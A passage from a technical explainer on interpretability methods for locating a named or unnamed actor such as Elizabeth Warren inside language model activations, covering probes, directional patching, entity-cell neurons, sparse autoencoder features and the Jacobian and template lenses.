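x′ = x − (v · x)v,

where x is the original activation. One direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the same property along another. A researcher can train a probe, remove its direction and repeat until new probes do no better than guessing.

After removing Warren's identity in this way, the researcher asks the model about her and about the control senators. If the model gets worse only at questions about Warren, it was probably using the removed information. If it also gets worse at questions about the control senators, the removal did general damage. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much damage to expect.

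A lack of change is harder to interpret. The model might not use Warren's identity, or it might have another copy of it at a different token or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

### Patching along a probe's direction

To test the direction that a probe has found, the researcher copies only the part of the activation that lies along it:

x_patched = x_B + (v · x_W − v · x_B)v,

where x_W is the activation from the Warren run, x_B is the one from the Baldwin run, and v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was in the Baldwin run.

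This seems like a direct test of whether the model uses the direction, but it can give a false positive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it with a tiny network. For an input x, the network computes three internal numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and then the output

y = 2h₂ + h₃,

which always equals x. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. Only the third normally passes the input on.

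Patching along the direction halfway between the first two numbers, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, changes the internal numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5. This happens even though the number that carries the signal stays at 1, because the patch uses the difference in the disconnected number between the two runs to change the dormant one.

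Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They searched for the direction that best controlled which name the model output, once inside an MLP block and once in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the margin by which the model scored the right name above the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the model scored the wrong name higher on average.

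| What they patched | Inside the layer 8 MLP block | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The clearest warning sign was in the MLP block, where patching a single direction had a substantial effect but replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches worked about equally well.

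They also found directions in GPT-2 XL that made it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the effect again vanished when they removed the disconnected part. Editing a fact could work by activating a dormant pathway, which may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers where the model doesn't seem to store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and consider these effects ordinary facts about how networks spread information across many numbers. They point out that in the tiny network, even the direction Makelov and colleagues regard as correct fails the test. Once its disconnected part is removed, patching from input 5 into input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

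They also object to the evidence from real models. The patch in the MLP block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. In the Eiffel Tower example, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so the direction may encode nothing more general than "give the other answer".

The reply shows that an effect disappearing when the disconnected part is removed doesn't prove an illusion. Its criticism of the single pairs also seems right, but doesn't apply to the Mary and John experiment, where Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names and sentences. They defend the 46.7% figure by arguing that several components usually share a task, so one can matter without changing the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues don't explain why replacing the whole MLP activation had no such effect. The two groups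 mostly agree on the practical question. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they changed the answer in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block.

A probe for Warren could have the same fault, since it learns from anything that varies with her name, including activations that no later layer uses. The risk is greatest inside MLP blocks. In GPT-2 small, at least three-quarters of the dimensions there are disconnected, whereas Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that was disconnected from all later components. It is therefore safer to test a probe's direction in the residual stream, preferably with prompts and control actors left out of the probe's training.

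Patching the whole activation at the same place gives a useful comparison. If that has an effect of 0.75 and patching only along the probe's direction has an effect of 0.10, the model uses information there that distinguishes Warren from Baldwin, but the probe's direction captures little of it.

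## Looking for neurons and features specific to one actor

A linear probe for Elizabeth Warren can use every number in an activation, so it works even if the model spreads her identity across all of them. Some researchers have instead looked for a single neuron or sparse autoencoder feature that represents one actor. Such a component would be easy to monitor, and switching it off would directly test what the model uses it for.

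The idea of a neuron specific to one person comes from neuroscience. Around 1969, Jerry Lettvin coined the term "grandmother cell" for a hypothetical neuron that responds only to a person's grandmother. Neuroscientists mostly used it as a caricature when arguing that the brain represents a person by a pattern across many neurons. In 2005, however, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded single neurons in epilepsy patients and found some that responded to one celebrity. One responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry, and to her written name. The researchers later argued that these were not grandmother cells, because a recording session can test only a small number of pictures and each neuron probably responds to other things too.

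*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) described similar neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. These were not exclusive either. The paper mentions a Donald Trump neuron that also responds, more weakly, to Mike Pence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, the Barack Obama neuron also responds to Michelle Obama.

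### Entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B

Yona and colleagues call neurons of this kind entity cells. To find a candidate for each of their 200 names, they gave the model short prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Some neurons are more active than others on any text, so they rescaled each activation a as

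z = (a − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on 399 generic prompts. They then gave each neuron a stability score,

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z),

calculated over the prompts about one name. A neuron with z-values of 8 and 9 scores about 145, while one with values of 3 and 14 has the same mean but scores only 13. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate for that name.

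A high score does not show that a neuron is specific to Trump, because the score compares prompts about him with generic text. A neuron that responded to every American president could also rank first. The researchers also used only two prompts per name. Qwen2.5-7B has about 530,000 MLP neurons, so some will have nearly equal values on both prompts by chance. The case for entity cells therefore depends mainly on what happens when the researchers change a neuron's activation.

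To suppress a neuron, they multiplied its activation by a factor α, lowering α in steps from 1 to −3. At 0 the neuron is off, and below 0 its output is reversed. They measured recall on a scale where 1 is the model's normal level and 0 is roughly its level for an unfamiliar name. With the Obama neuron at α = −3, recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump was still 0.996.

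Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed this test, meaning that suppressing them caused a substantial loss for the matching name without making the model's output collapse. They included neurons for 26 of 48 people, 56 of 82 places and 4 of 6 organisations. Trump, Al Gore and the European Union passed, but George W. Bush, Aung San Suu Kyi and China did not. The sample contained no companies or political parties.

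Yona and colleagues conclude that these neurons are necessary for recall. That seems too strong, because a factor of −3 reverses and triples a neuron's contribution rather than just removing it. This could disrupt recall even if the model didn't need the neuron for it. Results at α = 0 would be better evidence.

They also tested whether a neuron could bring back facts about someone the prompt did not name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the activations at X to their average over all the names. They then set one neuron to

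m + α(v − m),

where m is the neuron's average value over all the names, v is its value when the right name is present, and α is again a strength. The model knew 109 of 262 answers when the name was present, in the sense that the first token of a correct answer was among its five likeliest next tokens. Activating the right neuron recovered 63.3% of these. Leaving all neurons at their averages recovered 1.8%, and so did activating a neuron for a different name. Activating the top five neurons instead of one helped with only one more name.

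This is the best evidence that the neurons are specific, although neurons for similar people would be the most demanding control. The 63.3% is probably somewhat inflated because the researchers tried nine strengths from 1 to 200 for each name and reported the best one. They acknowledge that a fixed strength would be a stricter test. The higher strengths also push the neuron far outside its normal range.

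### Identity or the last word of the name?

The neurons respond to more than one way of writing a name. One neuron ranked first for both "FBI" and the agency's full name, another for Paris in several scripts, and the Obama neuron for most misspellings of his name. After Qwen2.5-7B was instruction-tuned, 190 of the 200 names kept the same neuron.

Some names in the full list share a neuron. Madrid has the same neuron as the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan has the same one as the Empire of Japan, and Troy has the same one as Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers recorded activations at the last token, so these neurons may simply respond to that word. But the last word doesn't always determine the neuron, since Mexico and New Mexico have different ones. The neuron shared by Troy and Helen of Troy passed the suppression test only for Troy.

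Six of the 26 people who passed are listed only as David, Francis, Jacob, Paul, Peter and Prince, so it is hard to say which Paul a "Paul" neuron represents. An obvious check in a study of Elizabeth Warren would be whether the same neuron also represents Earl Warren.

### Weaker results in other models

The results were much less consistent outside the Qwen family. To pass the injection test in this table, a neuron had to restore at least 30% of the answer's usual probability and clearly beat both controls.

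| Model | Neurons that passed suppression, out of 200 | Of those, passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

OLMo-7B looks fairly good here, but suppressing a neuron there also reduced recall about the control name. In the four models outside the Qwen family, misspellings, acronyms and translations led back to the same neuron only 30–50% of the time. Even in Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B, the Obama test was noisy, and Yona and colleagues used London and Paris as examples instead. All 200 names are also popular. A less famous senator, such as Tammy Baldwin, may well have no such neuron even in Qwen2.5-7B.

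The results may be weaker because models retrieve facts in several steps and have more than one way of doing it. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for a minimal set of layers that have to process a name before the model can answer a question about it. In their example, "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" (answer: "German"), no layer after the ninth needed to process her name. They then skipped as many of the earlier layers as they could, filling the gaps with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. The model answered "English" when they skipped straight to layer 5, but still answered "German" when they used layer 4 and then layer 8.

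In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed more than one layer, and these layers were often not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers, longer and deeper than the one the model normally used.

These findings are compatible with entity cells, since an early neuron could identify Merkel and later layers could then add facts about her. But they also mean that some of the 69 neurons that failed the suppression test in Qwen2.5-7B may still contribute to recall, if the model can also retrieve the same facts another way.

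### Finding a sparse autoencoder feature for one actor

A neuron is part of the model itself and may respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoder features, such as those Ferrando and colleagues found for known and unknown names, are each meant to have a single meaning. To find one for Warren, a researcher ranks the features, labels the most promising ones and tests them by steering.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, rank features by comparing three groups of texts. In a study of Warren, these could be passages about her (A), passages about her matched controls (B) and passages on unrelated subjects (C). The score of a feature is

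s = ½ [z(A − B) + z(A − C)],

where each letter stands for the feature's average activation in that group, and z rescales a difference using the mean and spread across all features. Because the score is an average, it is worth looking at both halves. A feature for senators in general would do well on A − C but poorly on A − B.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats each feature as a ready-made probe and measures how well it predicts existing human labels for texts, in this case the tags on Stack Exchange posts. A text is flagged if the feature is active on more than a set share of its tokens. The paper combines precision, the share of flagged texts that have the label, with recall, the share of labelled texts that are flagged. In a search for a Warren feature, high recall with low precision probably means that the feature represents a broader category, such as Democratic senators,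 while high precision with low recall suggests something narrower, such as her work on consumer debt.

The more common way to label a feature is to read the texts on which it is most active, or to have a language model read them. This works badly if the texts cover too few actors. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) includes a feature that is active on the word "Chicago". The words that activate it most strongly are "Toronto", "Chicago", "Atlanta", "Mumbai" and "Denver", so it seems to represent large cities. Someone who tested it only on texts about Chicago would have mislabeled it.

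To steer with a feature, Jørgensen and Hansen set its activation to a chosen value α. This amounts to changing the model's activation x to

x′ = x + (α − a)d,

where a is the feature's current activation and d is its direction. Setting α to 0 removes the feature, and a large α amplifies it. The formula starts from the original activation, so the autoencoder's errors in rebuilding x don't affect the result.

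### Why a feature's label may not predict its effect

A feature can detect a name very well and still have little influence on the output. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) trained a small sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small while it did the Mary and John task with 16 first names. Every name had a feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer and barely active when it was the other name in the text. The ten most selective features had an AUROC of 1.00 for distinguishing prompts where their name was the answer from prompts that didn't contain it. Yet removing one of them lowered the logit difference on its name's prompts by only about 0.7, from a baseline of about 3.8.

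When Munigety removed fifteen features at once, the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly. For any one prompt, most of those features belong to names other than the right answer, so the test is less demanding than it sounds. Still, it shows that the model can usually answer correctly without the feature for the right name.

The most selective features were not the most influential. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when he was not, but removing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.34. Removing the feature for "Jane", which was 19 times as active when Jane was the answer, lowered it by 1.16. Across the ten features, selectivity and effect had a correlation of −0.56, which could be chance in such a small sample.

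Rewording the prompts made a clearer difference. The features were still active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. The names were ordinary first names that did not refer to real people, and the autoencoder took its input from the position where the model was about to write the name. The features may therefore represent the next word more than any person.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer a partial explanation for such gaps: some features mainly detect things in the input and others mainly change the output. For each feature, they list the 20 vocabulary words closest to its direction. The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that are also on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find the listed word that the model now ranks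 highest. They calculate

P = (1 − r/V) p,

where r is the word's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it.

They scored 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and few features scored highly on both. One feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary", but steering with it did nothing useful, and at high strength the model repeated "school". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

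A feature active on the word "Warren" is therefore likely to be in an early layer and a poor choice for steering. The input score could also miss a genuine Warren feature. If the feature were active on "Warren" but its closest words were "Senate" and "bankruptcy", it would score zero.

Choosing features by output score improves steering. On AxBench, which rates steered text from 0 to 2, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement, but they compare against AxBench's own results, which were lower than the ones they got without filtering.

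Filtering also drops any concept without an effective feature, so it can show a researcher that the only Warren feature is unsuitable but can't provide a better one. Jørgensen and Hansen combined the same score with labels from their tagged posts. With this combination, steering worked nearly as well as LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute, but asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better.

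### Strength and context

The effect of a feature can also change with the strength of the steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer", because it was most active on phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model about itself and counted the disclaimers:

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
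|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Suppressing the feature at −1000 removed the disclaimers, so a researcher who tried only that setting would think the label was right, while one who tried only +1000 would think the feature prevented disclaimers. At +500, the model often adopted a contemplative, philosophical voice instead, although only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition.

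The evidence from Gemma 2 2B was cleaner. At a strength of −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, while answers written as a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, and most of the text remained fluent. A wider test of 50 features in Qwen found no other convincing case, but the strengths that changed the model's style also tended to garble the text.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that features can compensate for one another. Suppressing any one of three related features in Qwen at moderate strength left answers to unrelated requests intact, such as one for a tomato soup recipe, but suppressing all three replaced content with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 outputs. Changing the activations by about the same amount in random directions did this in only 6 of 2,400 outputs.

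The same checks would work for a feature that represents an actor, though none of these features does. If removing a Warren feature has no effect, the researcher can remove several related features together and compare the result with that of removing random directions of matching size.

The same feature can also have different effects in different prompts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied features in Gemma 2 2B that help determine which country the model places a city in. They removed each feature in at least eight contexts and compared how the logits of the whole vocabulary changed. Of the 10,632 features they could analyse in three autoencoders, only 25 pushed the logits in much the same direction each time. Between 14% and 36% of the features, depending on the autoencoder, had effects that varied in a small number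 of ways. Most of the others had no clear pattern.

This is a problem for anyone who wants a simple steering control, but it is not evidence that a feature fails to represent an actor. Removing Warren's identity should make "Massachusetts" less likely when the question is about her state and "Harvard" less likely when it is about her teaching. A feature that had the same effect in every prompt might just promote one word. The output score relies on a fixed list of words, so it seems better to judge an actor feature by the model's answers to varied questions about the actor.

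### Choosing between neurons, features and probes

| | Entity cell | Sparse autoencoder feature | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | A few prompts that contain the name | None to train the autoencoder, but labelled passages help in choosing a feature | Passages about the actor and matched controls |
| Main cost | Recording every MLP neuron | Training the autoencoder, unless someone has published one for the model | Collecting and labelling the passages |
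| Typical failures | No single neuron stands for the actor, or the neuron responds to part of the name | The feature covers a whole category, or its label does not predict its effect | The probe detects the topic or wording, or information that the model does not use |

Searching for a neuron takes little compute. Yona and colleagues ran each of their experiments on a single GPU. Finding features also takes fairly little compute if a suitable autoencoder already exists, as it does for Gemma 2. Jørgensen and Hansen could label and test features for most of their Stack Exchange sites within 24 hours on one high-end machine. The same autoencoder can be used for any number of actors, whereas each new actor needs a new probe.

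A search for neurons or features specific to one actor may find none, even if the model represents that actor. For example, a model may have no neuron dedicated to Warren, and an autoencoder may have learned a feature for Democratic senators but none for her. A probe avoids this problem because the researcher trains it on the actor in question.

A probe is therefore the natural starting point for detecting Warren. Neurons and features are more useful for interventions because the researcher can switch off a specific one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the neuron is worth trying first. In most other models, a single neuron is less likely to work, so a feature is probably the better choice, provided that removing it changes the model's answers about Warren but not about Amy Klobuchar.

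## Detecting an actor the text does not name

In nearly all the experiments so far, the prompt contained the actor's name, so a probe or a neuron could get some of its information from the name's tokens. A prompt about "the singer of 'Imagine'" does not contain the name, so if the activations carry John Lennon's identity, the model has derived it from stored information about the song. Real texts also often describe people without naming them, and a monitor that only recognises names would miss a reference such as "the senator who taught bankruptcy law at Harvard".

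A description can still contain words associated with the actor's name. "Imagine" and "Lennon" often appear near each other, so even static word embeddings might connect them. Researchers therefore like prompts that add a second step, such as "The senator who taught bankruptcy law at Harvard was born in the state of" (answer: "Oklahoma"). Asking which state she represents would be a weaker test, because the model could get from "Harvard" to "Massachusetts" without identifying Elizabeth Warren.

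### Two-step questions

Two 2024 studies examined how language models answer questions that describe a person or thing without naming it. A model can answer such a question in two steps, first identifying the unnamed person or thing and then using it to find the answer. Yang and colleagues tested whether models take the first step, and Biran and colleagues studied where in the model both steps happen. According to Cárdenas Piepereit, who reviews both studies, Biran and colleagues found that models take the first step in early layers and the second in late layers.

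This order can cause mistakes. Suppose that a model identifies Warren only in layer 20 but looks up birthplaces mainly in layers 10 to 18. Most of the lookup is then over before the model has identified her. Back-patching copies the late activation into an earlier layer, where the lookup layers can use it. Biran and colleagues corrected up to 66% of previously wrong answers this way, so a wrong answer to a two-step question is poor evidence that the model failed to identify the person.

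### From a description to a name

Cárdenas Piepereit looked at the first step alone, in three small models: Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini. He gave them descriptions of 200 objects, followed by "This object is called", and recorded the activation at "called". He then compared it with the activations for the object's name and for ten control names, which were about as familiar to the model and had about as many tokens. An object scored 1 if its own name was the closest match, 1/2 if it was the second closest, and so on. Guessing would give an average of

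(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11) / 11 ≈ 0.27.

At the best layer, the averages were 0.76 in Qwen2, 0.90 in SmolLM2 and 0.91 in Phi-3. If the activations held no information about the actor, even the best layer would rarely average more than 0.33.

The name is also the natural next word after "called", so a high score might only mean that the model is about to write it. Cárdenas Piepereit checked this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to an earlier activation. Three-quarters of the way through the layers, the logit lens scored 0.39–0.62, while the similarity measure scored 0.68–0.90. Removing both the direction that promotes the name's first token and the name's input embedding hardly changed the similarity scores. The activation therefore seems to contain information about the object beyond the next word.

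The patching results are less convincing, because the large effects came from copying whole descriptions. Copying only the activation at "called", halfway through the layers, made the right name no more likely than copying an activation from a closely related object. Three-quarters of the way through, it made the name about twice as likely in Qwen2 and SmolLM2 and about 70 times as likely in Phi-3, but by then the activation may mostly represent the next word. A third method, in which the model describes an activation in words, performed close to chance in Qwen2 and Phi-3 and only slightly better in SmolLM2.

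For some objects, the models could pick the right description from four but could not give the name. Patching whole descriptions raised the probability of the name less for these objects than for similar objects the models could name, but the similarity scores were not clearly lower. A model may thus hold some information about an identity it cannot name, although the comparison used only 15 to 34 pairs of objects per model.

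The results may not carry over to people and organisations. A good description of a teapot is more or less a definition, so the word follows from the meaning. The name "Lennon" does not follow from having written "Imagine", so the model has to recall it as a separate fact. A description of a person also has to single out one individual among many similar ones, whereas a common noun covers every object of its kind. The patches did worst on controls that used a related object, and for a senator the closest equivalent would be another senator with a similar career.

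### How the Jacobian lens works

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which needs no labelled examples of the actor. The lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either next or later in the text. The researchers tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

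The first step is to calculate how a tiny change to the activation h at token t would pass through the remaining layers and slightly alter the final-layer activations at t and at every later token. A matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian describes this effect.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever that prompt happens to require. To isolate the general tendency, the researchers average over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

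J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t.

This gives one matrix for each layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual output step:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where norm rescales the vector, W gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens at the top of the list are the readout. Leaving out J gives the logit lens, which works well in late layers but often produces meaningless fragments earlier on.

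Each token also has its own J-lens vector, a direction in activation space that disposes the model to say that token. The researchers use these vectors to swap one concept for another. They work out how much of each vector the activation contains, then exchange the two amounts:

h′ = h + (c₂ − c₁)v₁ + (c₁ − c₂)v₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are the vectors for the old and new concepts, and c₁ and c₂ are the amounts. If c₁ is 3.0 and c₂ is 0.5, the swap subtracts 2.5 times the old vector and adds 2.5 times the new one. The rest of the activation stays the same. Ordinary activation patching needs a second prompt to copy from, but this swap does not.

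In Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, they tend to show concepts the model is working with, and after that they mainly show the next token. A lens fitted on as few as ten prompts already beat the logit lens at finding steps the model leaves unstated. The code is public, and an online version is available for open models, but the researchers do not know how well the lens works in small models.

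### Swapping a step that the model never states

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. In Sonnet 4.5, "spider" appeared in the middle-layer readouts, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers repeated this with 50 two-step questions, each time swapping in a random alternative of the same type. The answer that matched the swap became the model's top prediction in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

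The vector for "ant" might contain a bit of "6", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers compared these swaps with swaps of the answers themselves. Swapping the unspoken step worked about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses the step to calculate the answer.

The experiments on countries come closest to testing for actors. The researchers applied the same swap, from France to China, to questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. A vector that only promoted one word could not do this. Because the prompts named France, they test whether the model uses the country's identity rather than whether it can infer it. Swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 cases for countries and none of 48 for number words, with months and animals in between. They tended to fail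 where the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens vector.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also measures how much of a concept's representation the lens can capture. The J-space is the set of activations that are sums of positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. To get a vector for a concept, the researchers recorded the activation after "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. A median of only 6–7% of the resulting vector's variance was in the J-space.

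The researchers then tested each part separately. In the first experiment, the model selected an item in a category, such as a sport, and output its name. They swapped in another item and counted how often it reached the model's top five outputs. In the second, they used 90 two-step questions and counted how often the new answer was the top output. The concept vectors in this experiment were difference-of-means probes for the unspoken step, typically with 10–15% of their variance in the J-space.

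| What they swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside it | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside it, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Two features of the method make the naming result less surprising. The lens is built from effects on the output, so its vectors should influence what the model names. The researchers also scaled every change to the same size. A part with 6–7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length, so the scaling made it nearly four times as strong relative to the rest. The two-step questions are better evidence because the model never says the word that the researchers swap.

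Given these results, most of what a difference-of-means probe for an actor captures may have little direct effect on the answer, even if it is excellent for detection. Splitting the probe's direction into the two parts and swapping along each would show whether this is true of a probe for Warren.

The lens can also list a concept that the model isn't using for the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. With a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed both the model's answer about which language it was and its example of a famous author, from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. With the same swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, although "Spanish" was in the readouts there too. A model might similarly adjust its tone towards a senator it has recognised without that effect passing through the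 J-space, so a swap that has no effect doesn't prove that the senator's identity is irrelevant.

Long documents are another difficulty. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the top 25 of the readouts at any point included only about six of the words it had read so far. An actor described on the first page may therefore be missing from later readouts, even though the model can still look back at the description. The readout is also only a list of words, so if it includes "Warren" and "Trump", it doesn't show which of them is criticising the other, or whether "Warren" means the senator or Warren Buffett.

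### Names with several tokens

The J-lens has one vector per token, which seriously limits its use for studying actors because most names have several tokens. For the composer of *Swan Lake*, it can at best return a fragment of "Tchaikovsky", such as "tch".

The researchers' main solution is the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word but stop just before it. The researchers averaged the activations at the ends of these passages and calculated

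t = (C + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where μ_w is the average for the word, μ is the average for all words, C describes how the activations vary together, and λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. This is almost the same as the corrected difference of means that Marks and Tegmark recommend for probes. A researcher could make a template for "Elizabeth Warren" in the same way, from passages that describe her and stop where her name would come.

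The template lens also worked on a real person whom the prompt did not name. When the researchers asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". After they replaced the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven one, it answered "German". The reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven, but swapping the J-lens vectors of the two names' first tokens did not work. On a larger set of two-step questions, the J-lens became much less reliable as the unspoken name or word got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length.

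Templates require the researcher to choose the names in advance, and each name takes a few hundred runs of the model. Some words also appear near the top of the readouts for unrelated texts. More seriously, on two-step questions the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early and misses the unspoken step, perhaps because the templates come from passages where the model is about to say the word. An experimental extension, the oracle lens, produces short phrases without a fixed list, but it requires training two more models.

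Entity mention reconstruction, which Morand and colleagues used to recover whole names from single activations, can also produce names of any length without a list of candidates. They call it the Entity Lens when they apply it to every token in a text. They tried it in Phi-2 on the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark", and it produced "Paris" for "City of Lights" and "Eiffel Tower" at "landmark". Neither name is in the phrase. This example does not show how often the method can identify unnamed entities, and the success rates they report are for names that the text did contain.

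In a related experiment, Morand and colleagues learned a linear map from the activations of landmarks to those of their countries, using only 50 examples. When they decoded the mapped activations, they got the exact country name 74% of the time. They included only facts the model already knew, so this shows that the name of a related place can be recovered from an activation, but not how often a model infers the place unprompted.

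The Entity Lens seems risky as a detector. It gives one name per activation, with no ranking of alternatives. Its training examples are all real mentions of named things, so it may well produce a name even where the model represents no particular entity. When it fails on written names, the wrong answer tends to be close in meaning to the right one, so a description of Warren could produce the name of another senator. Researchers should test it on descriptions that fit nobody to measure how often it names an actor anyway.

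### Lens or probe?

A lens can be applied to any actor without labelled data, but it may still classify poorly. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau et al., 2026) compared a J-lens with trained probes. Two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, navigated small grids, reasoning in text before each move. The task was to predict from an activation in this reasoning whether the model would currently move up, down, left or right.

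When the researchers took whichever direction the J-lens ranked highest, accuracy was 26.6% in GPT-OSS and 33.2% in Qwen, compared with 25% for guessing. Linear probes at the same layers reached 80.0% in GPT-OSS and 50.3% in Qwen, using token positions that the lens had helped choose.

The choice of positions is where the lens was useful. Dimofte and colleagues made a list of several hundred tokens to do with direction, including translations, and added up the probabilities that the lens gave them:

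loudness = log Σ lens(h)_v,

where the sum runs over every token v on the list. For GPT-OSS, a linear probe trained on random positions was right 65.5% of the time on other random positions and 75.1% of the time on the loudest ones. The general pattern remained after the researchers removed all direction words and the two tokens on either side of each. Loudness for words about the grid's layout did not predict the accuracy of the direction probes, so the measure isn't just finding tokens that are informative about everything.

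Loudness was less helpful for choosing a layer. In GPT-OSS, the loudest layer was slightly worse than the best one, and choosing a middle layer would have worked about as well.

The study covers only one kind of task and no actors, but its approach is easy to adapt. For Warren, the list might contain her surname, "senator", "bankruptcy" and the names of agencies she worked on. The researcher would use the list to find promising tokens in passages that describe her without naming her, then apply a probe to those tokens. The list would also pick up other senators, so the probe would still need matched controls. Probes trained on random positions worked better across the whole text, so it is probably best to train on a broad sample and use loudness to decide which of the probe's scores to trust.

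### A represented actor or a likely next word?

If "Warren" appears near the top of a readout, the model may have identified her, or it may just be about to write the word. The same ambiguity applies to the sparse autoencoder features for first names in GPT-2 small, because they came from the position where the model was about to write the name.

The simplest precaution against mistaking next-word prediction for a representation of the actor is to read the activation where the name would not come next. In "The senator who taught bankruptcy law at Harvard voted against the bill", the word after "Harvard" is probably a verb, so "Warren" in a middle-layer readout there is hard to explain as a prediction of the next word. The researcher can confirm this by checking that "Warren" isn't among the model's most likely next tokens.

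The choice of lens also matters, because being good at predicting the model's output is a disadvantage when looking for an unnamed actor. The tuned lens, an older method, learns to predict the final output from each layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares it with the J-lens on an example where the unspoken step was "Mars" and the answer was "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, while the J-lens went from "color" to "Mars" to "red".

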